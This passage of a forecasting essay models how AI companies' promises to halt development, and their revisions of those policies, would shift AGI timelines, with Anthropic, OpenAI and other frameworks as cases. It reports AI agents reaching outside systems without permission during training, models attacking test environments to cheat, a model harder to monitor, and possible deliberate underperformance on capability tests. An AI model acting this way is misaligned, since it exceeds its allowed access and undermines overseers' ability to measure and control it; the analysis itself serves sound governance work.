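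A switch shows what a halt would do but not how likely a halt is. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) shows one way to include the likelihood of political events. It multiplies the probabilities of a series of necessary steps in software, hardware and society, each conditional on the steps before it, and gets 0.4%. This format suits a yes-or-no question with a deadline but is a poor fit for a four-month halt, which changes the answer only if the milestone would otherwise have arrived in the last four months before the deadline.

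The next treatment is a constant yearly chance of a halt. A 10% chance each year is easy to explain and program, and it is reasonable for events that have little to do with how capable AI is, such as a court order or a fire at a data centre. For promises, however, it wrongly makes a halt more likely when progress is slow. At 10% a year, a world that needs two years to reach the milestone has a 19% chance of a halt on the way, and one that needs six years has a 47% chance. Under the safeguard rule, slow progress should make a halt less likely, because the people building the safeguards have more time to finish before the models become dangerous.

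The third treatment makes the halt endogenous, as in the loop above. Capability triggers the halt, the safeguards determine how long it lasts, and the company's situation determines whether it complies. A forecaster could start with some odds of compliance and adjust them for the company's lead over its rivals, how many months its cash would last, and the legal penalty for continuing. Nobody has the data to estimate these adjustments well, but even made-up values show why the adjustments matter.

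Suppose Larkfield has a two-month lead. Its odds of complying are even if it expects the halt to last as long as that lead, and they fall by a quarter for each further month. At the slower pace of progress it faces a four-month halt, two months longer than its lead, so it complies with a probability of 36%. At the faster pace it faces a twelve-month halt and complies with a probability of 5%. If it completes any halt it starts, the average halt, weighted by the probability of compliance, is 1.4 months in the slow case and 0.6 in the fast one. Faster progress lengthens the halt Larkfield has promised, but also gives it more reason to break the promise.

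Neither a switch nor a constant rate can produce this result, which seems reason enough to prefer the endogenous version for promises. A constant rate can still be included for halts caused by accidents and court orders. The endogenous version has more parameters to guess, and a forecaster who can't say anything useful about a company's cash or the law would do better to leave those parameters out and give p a wide range.

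### Published models that come close

No published timeline model appears to include a company's own promise to halt, with a capability trigger, a chance of compliance and a halt length that depends on safeguards. The closest is *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan, which models the period between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, a regulator caps the monthly risk of losing control of AI, and a company that would exceed the cap has to slow down. More capable AI systems are riskier, but safety research reduces the risk from every later system.

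Gan also derives the shortest pause that keeps all later risk under the cap. This pause works like the safeguard rule, except that the model calculates R. At full speed, the risk at the end of the period is about 24 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 4.6 times. If the company pauses at once and moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, each halving takes about 3.7 months, and the pause lasts about 17 months. These numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and on a guess about how productive safety research is. A related rule slows the company just enough to stay below the cap. Under that rule, the delay is 12 months with Gan's central guess, 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

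Gan's model doesn't include a probability of compliance, because Gan asks what the rule achieves if the company follows it. It also doesn't account for faulty tests. The model starts when the Automated Coder milestone is reached, so it can't be used to estimate how an earlier halt would change that milestone's date.

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), does model compliance. In it, two countries agree to pause, but each could secretly carry on. They keep the agreement only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than they gain from cooperating. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to reach the frontier, leaving the other less time to respond. Deterrence therefore takes more monitoring every month. In Gan's example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. It can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs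 half as much, and can't start at all if monitoring costs twice as much.

A company's promise is different from a treaty, but it too may become harder to keep as chips accumulate and rivals get closer. Step 5 of the loop therefore checks every week whether the company abandons the halt. A forecaster who draws compliance only once, on the day of the positive test, assumes that a company willing to stop for a week is willing to stop for two years.

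### Companies that see the threshold coming

The loop so far assumes that Larkfield doesn't see its threshold coming. But Larkfield can read its own test results, and after two break-ins in March it can tell that five may not be far off.

The company might respond by hiring more builders. That brings R forward, and the model can represent this by making R depend on how close x is to K. The company may lose a little speed if it takes the builders' wages from its research budget, but it might avoid the halt altogether.

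Larkfield might also raise the threshold. Suppose it decides that five break-ins was too cautious and picks a higher number, which its models reach at a horizon of 32 hours instead of 16. They now cross the threshold after 30 months, two months after the storage is ready, so Larkfield doesn't halt and breaks no promise that is still in force. To allow for this, the forecaster can add a chance that K rises as x approaches it, and should count such a change as a move to "promise revised". Otherwise the simulation will count the original promise as kept.

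A company could keep its threshold but interfere with the test. The AI Futures Project worries that companies under capability-based limits might train their AIs to underperform on tests of AI research ability. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the AI extra training on such tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. In the forecasting model, such underperformance raises the chance that a test misses the ability, and auditing lowers that chance.

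Disagreement about the results can have the same effect as a bad test. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that waits for the Automated Coder milestone before slowing AI down may never do so, because AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that this one has arrived. At the faster pace, Larkfield's models take eight months to go from the threshold to the milestone. If its board argues about the test results for nine months, the halt begins a month after the milestone it was supposed to delay.

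### Forecasts that change the promise

Larkfield can read forecasts, and a forecast of a long halt gives the company a reason to avoid one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, quotes Franklin as saying that plans and predictions often go wrong because their makers underrate how people will respond to them.

Suppose Larkfield will halt for four months if nobody publishes a forecast, but if someone does, it will speed up its builders enough to shorten the halt by a third of the predicted length. If the forecaster publishes four months, the company shortens the halt by 1.3 months, to 2.7, and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes three months, the company shortens the halt by one month, to three. Three months is therefore a fixed point, a forecast that is still right after the company has reacted to it. A simulation can find a fixed point by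 treating its own forecast as one the company has read, running again, and repeating until the forecast stops changing.

Sometimes there is no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays correct once the company acts on it. If Larkfield drops its promise whenever it expects a halt of more than three months, and otherwise halts for four, then a forecast of four months leads to no halt and a forecast of zero leads to a four-month halt. In that case, it is better to publish both branches and say what would lead to each. In most cases, though, I expect the forecast to have little effect on the company's decision, because the company knows more about its own safeguards than any outsider does.

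### Trends fitted in years without halts

In the early 1970s, economists' models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models could forecast the next few months well and still be useless for judging a new policy. Their equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect.

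In his example, sellers see the price of their own goods before they see prices everywhere else. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller thinks demand for their own goods has risen and produces more, so the data show high inflation alongside high output. But if a government tries to use this relationship by keeping inflation high, sellers come to expect the inflation and no longer produce more in response, so the relationship breaks down.

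AI trends have the same weakness. The doubling time of the time horizon is estimated from years when investors and researchers had little reason to expect a long halt. If investors start to expect one at 16 hours, they may buy fewer chips. Companies may also rush to finish their largest training runs before the threshold. Either response changes g before any halt begins, and a simulation that changes the pace only in the "halted" state will leave this out. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out, Lucas was criticising models that were already dynamic, so adding states and a weekly clock doesn't resolve his objection.

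*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that the old relationships can survive a policy change so modest that the public takes a long time to notice it. A two-week stop at one company might be modest enough. But a six-month halt at the leading company would be widely reported, and Lucas warned that some policies change behaviour at once. A temporary income tax, for example, immediately raises the share of their remaining income that people spend.

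Lucas suggested making the behaviour in the model depend on the policy rule. He thought this might work when the rule was public and well understood, but saw little hope for it when officials made a series of unexplained decisions. A promise with a clear threshold and test is therefore easier to model than a vague promise to be careful. But the forecaster would still need data on how investors behave under different promises, and there is very little.

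A more practical answer is to separate the relationships a halt would probably change from those it probably wouldn't. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where training compute varied but the algorithms didn't. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the comparison covered only two families. Still, an investor's fear of a halt seems unlikely to change what a given amount of training does to a model.

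The growth of compute depends on how much people decide to buy. *GATE* (2025) calculates investment inside the model, and a forecaster could extend it so that investors spend less when they expect a halt. The promise would then affect the supply of compute without changing the measured link between compute and ability.

### Counting the same delay twice

A trend fitted to release dates already includes the delay from routine testing. A constant delay doesn't affect the trend's slope, but a delay that grew over the years would have changed it.

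Suppose that over three years, companies lengthened their testing from one month to four. The last model finished training 36 months after the first did, but was released 39 months after the first was. If ability doubled every six months, a line fitted to the release dates gives a doubling time of six and a half months. Over the six doublings to Larkfield's milestone, that error adds three months. A forecaster who then adds a separate three-month delay for testing counts part of the testing delay twice.

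A forecaster can avoid counting testing time and halts twice by fitting the trend to the dates on which models finished training, with any recorded halts subtracted from the calendar, and then adding testing and halts back in the simulation. Companies publish release dates far more often than training dates, so the forecaster may have to estimate the testing time for each model. If that is impossible, it is safer to leave routine testing in the trend and use the "halted" state only for stops longer than any in the data.

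## What have AI companies promised, and how have the promises changed?

A forecaster who wants to replace Larkfield with a real company needs to look in that company's published safety policy for its threshold, the scope of its halt and its rule for resuming. Anthropic's policy is the clearest example of a promise changing before the company had to keep it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The most drastic revision, in February 2026, removed its promise to stop.

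### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't meet the safeguards for a level in time. The exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, when Anthropic could loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

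That version also used units closer to a timeline model's than any later version did. Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. At the twelvefold annual growth in the earlier example, a sixfold buffer lasts almost nine months. Version 2.0, of October 2024, dropped the number. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the science of evaluation isn't mature enough for confident predictions about the right buffer. Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. For Larkfield, the same change would raise the average wait for the next test from six weeks to three months.

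Anthropic kept the promise itself through these changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But since version 2.0, a footnote had included a wider exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then add little to the danger. It would have to admit publicly how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

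Smaller revisions made the safeguards easier to finish. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its level-3 security had to withstand, and that same month it activated the level-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic explained that the biological danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and much less from employees stealing the model. That is plausible, but an easier safeguard also brings R forward, and the simulation should assume that a company nearing its threshold is likely to make such changes.

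### Why Anthropic removed it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old policy would have required the strongest safeguards before Anthropic could continue. Those safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

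Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. It said the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one didn't give it a strong case for action by other companies or governments. It also said that the American political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

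These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If a cautious developer stops and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument has force, and a timeline model gives the same result for dates, since a halt by one company delays the first arrival by no more than the follower gap. But the argument supports a promise that depends on what rivals do, which is weaker than the old promise but stronger than none. Anthropic also made a promise of this kind, in an appendix.

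### Appendix A: stopping only if the rivals allow it

The commitments in Appendix A apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In two cases, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if necessary.

- **It has the lead.** Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
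- **Everyone else is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments of that kind. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

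Anthropic promises no delay in the case that seems most likely, in which a rival is close behind and its safeguards are poor or unknown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". With rivals that close, it would be hard to have clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon. The other case requires every competitor to have a strong argument. If there are four competitors and each independently has a 50% chance of having one, the chance that all four do is only 6%.

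The lead clause also changes the formula for the length of a halt. Let G be the follower gap and m the smallest lead that Anthropic would still call significant. A company that stops completely loses a month of lead every month, so its halt lasts

L = max(0, min(R − D, G − m)).

Larkfield's storage would be ready four months after the positive test. If the company's lead is two months and it regards a lead of less than one month as insignificant, it halts for one month instead of four. Halting only part of its work would use up the lead more slowly and allow a longer halt, but it wouldn't increase the delay to the milestone, which can't exceed G − m. Under this clause, a forecaster needs the safeguard date only if the safeguards would be ready before the lead runs out.

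### Was a promise broken?

*Responsible scaling policy v3*, a post defending the rewrite, gives the personal views of someone at Anthropic. It points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

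The wording helps explain that impression, because a company that calls its policy a public commitment not to train dangerous models invites people to rely on it, and some of them won't read the footnotes. Anthropic also didn't need the footnote about competitors, because it used its general power to amend the policy. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a cautious developer stops while others press on, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew the promise by a procedure that the promise had always included, which is different from an ordinary breach, in which a model crosses the threshold and the company carries on regardless. People who had relied on the promise were still entitled to feel let down, because a commitment that a company can withdraw once it becomes hard to keep protects them only until then.

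The research centre GovAI takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is harsher about Anthropic's wider strategy of leading by example. He thinks that even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate", and that the company only sometimes does the right thing when that goes against its own interests.

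The simulation has a "promise revised" state, and forecasters can use Anthropic's withdrawal to estimate how often companies enter it, without assigning blame. Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months. OpenAI had gone 32 months with some form of promise to stop development at its highest risk level when it announced a rewrite in August 2026. One withdrawal in 61 company-months suggests a chance of about 18% a year. But with only one event, a 90% interval runs from 1% to 61%, and the true rate probably rises as a company approaches its threshold.

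### From version 3.0 to December 2026

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made it clearer that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it doesn't oblige the company to do anything. It is still relevant to forecasters, because a halt can happen without a promise. In November, for example, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no clause had required it.

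Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The Trust can now request an external review of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4 rewrote the one for automated research. On 2 December Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version.

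According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic intends to publish a policy on the pace of research by that date, or else explain why it hasn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is a conditional commitment of a sort, but only Anthropic can judge whether the condition has been met.

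He also announced an experimental rule that is much easier to model. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. This delays the research by less than 14 days, because the researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose about 2.3 days of progress by waiting.

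### The Seoul commitments and the other companies

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. "In the extreme", they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and no one can enforce the promise. But it makes no exception for what competitors do, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position that it can't commit to the strongest safeguards on its own.

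OpenAI promised in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, to develop a model further only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below "critical". The April 2025 version sets High and Critical levels of ability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. At the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified, though not necessarily built, safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's.

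Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting this framework after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. If OpenAI makes that a rule, training will stop unless someone has made the case for safety, whereas at present it continues unless a test shows danger. Forecasters would then have to allow, in every run, for the time needed to write and approve the case and for some chance of rejection.

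It has also become less clear who assesses the danger at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, including one for AI that substantially accelerates AI research and one for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI algorithms. In the February 2025 version, the response to a model near such a level "may" include putting release or further development on hold. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models at the AI research levels, which matters for timelines because internal use is how a model speeds up the development of its successor. DeepMind also warns that its adoption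 of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not automated AI research. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", this commitment wouldn't apply if a competitor had already released a model with the same ability.

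xAI's framework, of August 2025, has the most precise numbers, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology. These measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, so a model of any ability can meet them if it refuses reliably enough. The nearest thing to a halt is a temporary shutdown of a system whose continued running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe.

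| Policy | Threshold | Who judges | What stops | What ends the halt | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Stated abilities in weapons and AI research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Training and release | Required safeguards in place | Rival passes the threshold without safeguards; board can amend |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Automated AI research, for Appendix A | The same two; board and trust must also approve if the case leans on rivals' risks | Development and release, "as needed" | Strong argument for safety, parity with careful rivals, or loss of the lead | No promise if a close rival is careless; board can amend |
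| OpenAI (April 2025) | Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group | Further development | Safeguards specified | Rival releases a high-risk system; company can amend |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Critical capability levels, including AI research | Internal governance bodies | Possibly release, internal use or development | Adequate mitigations | Adoption may depend on rivals; company can amend |
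| Meta (February 2025) | Unique enabling of a catastrophe | Senior leadership | Development; only release at the level below | Risk mitigated | Implied by "uniquely"; company can amend |
| xAI (August 2025) | Rates of harmful or dishonest answers | The company | Possibly the running system | A more targeted response | Company can amend |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risk the company itself calls intolerable | Each company | Development and release | Risk below the threshold | None for rivals; companies set and revise the thresholds |

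Laws in California and New York now require large developers to publish policies like these, but the companies still write the thresholds.

### Thresholds that fit on a model's scale

Thresholds for automated AI research are the easiest to place in a timeline model, because such models already calculate how fast AI is improving and how much of the research AI does. One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. That is harder than the Automated Coder milestone, which concerns only software engineers, and a little easier than the superhuman AI researcher milestone, which requires AI to outperform the best human researchers, not just replace the staff.

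Alternatively, AI progress could double in speed for reasons plausibly related to automated research. Anthropic defines this as two years' progress in one. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If AI speeds up only the algorithms and compute still triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Researchers' productivity may have to rise even more, and Anthropic warns against equating it with the pace of progress.

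The choice of baseline matters as well. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared progress with the fixed period from 2018 to 2024. Since version 3.4 it has required double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. In a simulation, the company crosses the threshold when

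g ≥ 2 × max(g₀, g*),

where g is the current pace, g₀ the pace expected without AI's help and g* the fastest earlier one, all measured on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose that effective compute once grew ninefold a year without AI's help. Chips then become scarce, and growth would fall to threefold a year, but AI research assistants restore it to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, since ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases, but the company hasn't crossed the threshold because growth is no faster than before. Anthropic intended this result, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, which isn't happening here. A modeller who triggers the halt as soon as AI doubles the pace would therefore trigger it too early.

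The choice of baseline can also mean that the threshold is reached later. If the time horizon doubled twice a year from 2018 to 2024, version 3.0 implies a threshold of four doublings a year. If a company then reached three doublings a year by hiring and buying chips, the newer definition implies a threshold of six.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is far higher. The company would reach it by having a superhuman AI research scientist, or by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. If a horizon normally doubles every six months, Anthropic's threshold corresponds to doubling every three months and OpenAI's to doubling about every five weeks. DeepMind's framework refers to "substantially" faster progress and gives no figure. A forecaster who uses one threshold for all the companies will therefore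 predict some halts at the wrong time, and perhaps in the wrong order.

Even the numerical thresholds are hard to check against real data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July, when the company estimated the acceleration at less than double. Better data may be coming, as Anthropic has begun to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

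### Thresholds that don't fit

No timeline model calculates biological ability. Anthropic's upper threshold for biology and chemistry applies when a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological or chemical weapon. A time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't show when that will happen, and training data on biology may matter more than general ability. The forecaster can only estimate a separate range of dates for reaching the threshold and assume some correlation with the general trend. An error in those dates has little effect on the milestone forecast, because Anthropic's planned safeguards for this threshold are mostly restrictions on what customers can do and protection against theft, which delay or limit a release while research continues.

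Cyber ability is an intermediate case. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, so a forecaster could fit a curve from time horizon to success at hacking, but the threshold isn't defined in those terms. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. "Many" could mean ten or a thousand. The best evidence of where the threshold lies is a single observation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company had judged in September that Astra had reached this level. A forecaster could put the cyber threshold at Astra's general level of ability, with a wide margin for other companies' models.

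Another Anthropic threshold depends on how AI systems are used as well as what they can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects later on. A company can delay crossing this threshold by giving its AI systems less access, but it then gets less research out of them. A forecasting model therefore needs a variable for how freely the company uses its own AI.

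### What a modeller still has to guess

The simulation assumed that a company notices its threshold some time after crossing it. Anthropic's definition allows it to "observe or expect" a doubling, so it can also decide that it has met the threshold before the doubling happens. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that this happened in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. In such cases, a modeller has to predict what the company will forecast. OpenAI's trigger date, D, is uncertain because it could be either of two dates. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level. These dates are nearly four weeks apart, which is longer than some of the halts that a forecaster might be trying to model.

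The scope of a halt is just as unclear. "Further development" could mean work on the dangerous model, work on every model at least as capable, or the experiments that lead to the next model. After the August finding, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic's wording, "delay AI development and deployment as needed", sets no minimum. If a company stops one training run and moves the chips to another, the right value of s may be close to zero.

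Anthropic's safeguard date also depends on persuasion. In Larkfield's case, R was the date builders finished a storage system, which anyone could have inspected. Anthropic needs a "strong argument", and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is strong enough. The board has to approve only if the argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies are taking anyway. External reviewers may criticise the reasoning but can't veto the decision. If the company is losing its lead because of a halt, the same two people have a reason to accept the argument sooner, so R should depend on the follower gap as well as on the engineering.

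A forecaster can run the model once with a strict reading of each policy and once with a lenient one. On a strict reading of the 2023 clause, Larkfield stops everything for four months. On a lenient reading of Appendix A, with a rival two months behind and the rival's safeguards unknown, Larkfield has promised nothing and doesn't stop. Both results assume that Larkfield keeps its word. Publishing the average, a two-month halt, would hide that Larkfield halts under one reading and not under the other.

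The policy's wording can also change while the forecast is in use. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, and the company only has to publish it on or before the day it takes effect. A forecaster who keeps the same wording throughout a two-year simulation assumes that a policy with five new versions in 2026 will have none in 2027 or 2028.

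## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

In 2025, companies whose models reached a threshold released them with extra safeguards rather than halting. The first halts came in the summer of 2026. Most were at OpenAI, and only one resulted from a written threshold.

### Releases with added safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used its level-3 safeguards (ASL-3). Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It said it could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. They included filters that block dangerous answers about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic announced no halt in training, and on the same day it released a smaller model, Claude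 Sonnet 4, under the older safeguards.

In Larkfield's terms, the storage was ready before the fifth break-in, helped by the easier security standard that Anthropic had adopted that month.

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology and described the safeguards it would add. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology as a precaution. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release at the High level, and during development only at the Critical level, so OpenAI had no reason under the framework to stop training in either case.

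Google DeepMind sets an early-warning level below each of its thresholds, which serves the purpose Anthropic's sixfold buffer was once meant to serve. In 2025, DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks but not the threshold itself. The company sped up its work on safeguards and kept offering the model.

These cases don't help a forecaster estimate the compliance probability, p, because in each one either the safeguards were ready, the rule applied only to release, or the model hadn't reached the threshold.

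### OpenAI's first pause

Both of OpenAI's general pauses in 2026 came after its AI agents reached outside systems without permission during training or testing. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company discovered the first incident on 20 July and paused training for two weeks in late July.

On 18 August, OpenAI described its halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for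 two weeks* that smaller training runs and evaluations had resumed by 18 August, and that other research and product work continued.

The largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of the Astra model, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI hasn't published when the hold began. If it began in the last twelve days of July, it lasted between four and five and a half weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

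A second halt overlapped with this one. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it paused the Astra activities that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August "a significant number" were still paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first, so the work that added most to Astra's abilities may have waited longest.

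OpenAI did not decide that Astra was Critical until 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. So the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. A forecaster could represent this in the simulation as a first positive test followed by a few weeks of checking.

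### How late was Astra?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the August announcement. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders can't say exactly how late the release was, but there was certainly some delay. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the release. According to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official told Axios in August that the company had informed the administration of its plan to do so. The 7 August finding can't have delayed the release by more than 27 days, the time between the two. Counting from 20 July, to include the first incident, the limit is 45 days. The true delay is probably well below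 either figure, since OpenAI would have spent some of that time on ordinary testing.

A delay of this size wouldn't show up in METR's trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model released 27 days late has a horizon about 14% shorter than the trend predicts for its release date. METR's interval for the model that surprised Cotra was far wider than that.

The release date also matters less for a timeline model than the date when OpenAI's researchers could use Astra in their own work. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal uses of Astra with tools on 7 August, so its researchers were already running it that way by then. Some of the delay therefore affected only customers.

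OpenAI decided for itself that the safeguards were ready. On 1 September it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in its tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tasks where a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Axios reports that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, and that OpenAI called this decline serious. A stricter company could have seen the same results and held Astra back until monitoring improved, so the safeguard date, R, was partly OpenAI's choice.

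### OpenAI's second pause

After the second incident, on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run involved. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, broadly defined. It would resume after confirming that the gap in its controls was closed and testing the system further by attacking it.

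This halt was much wider than the one in July, though its exact scope is unclear. Kahn quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. If that was literally true, researchers couldn't even ask such a model for advice, which they could still do if only work with tools had stopped.

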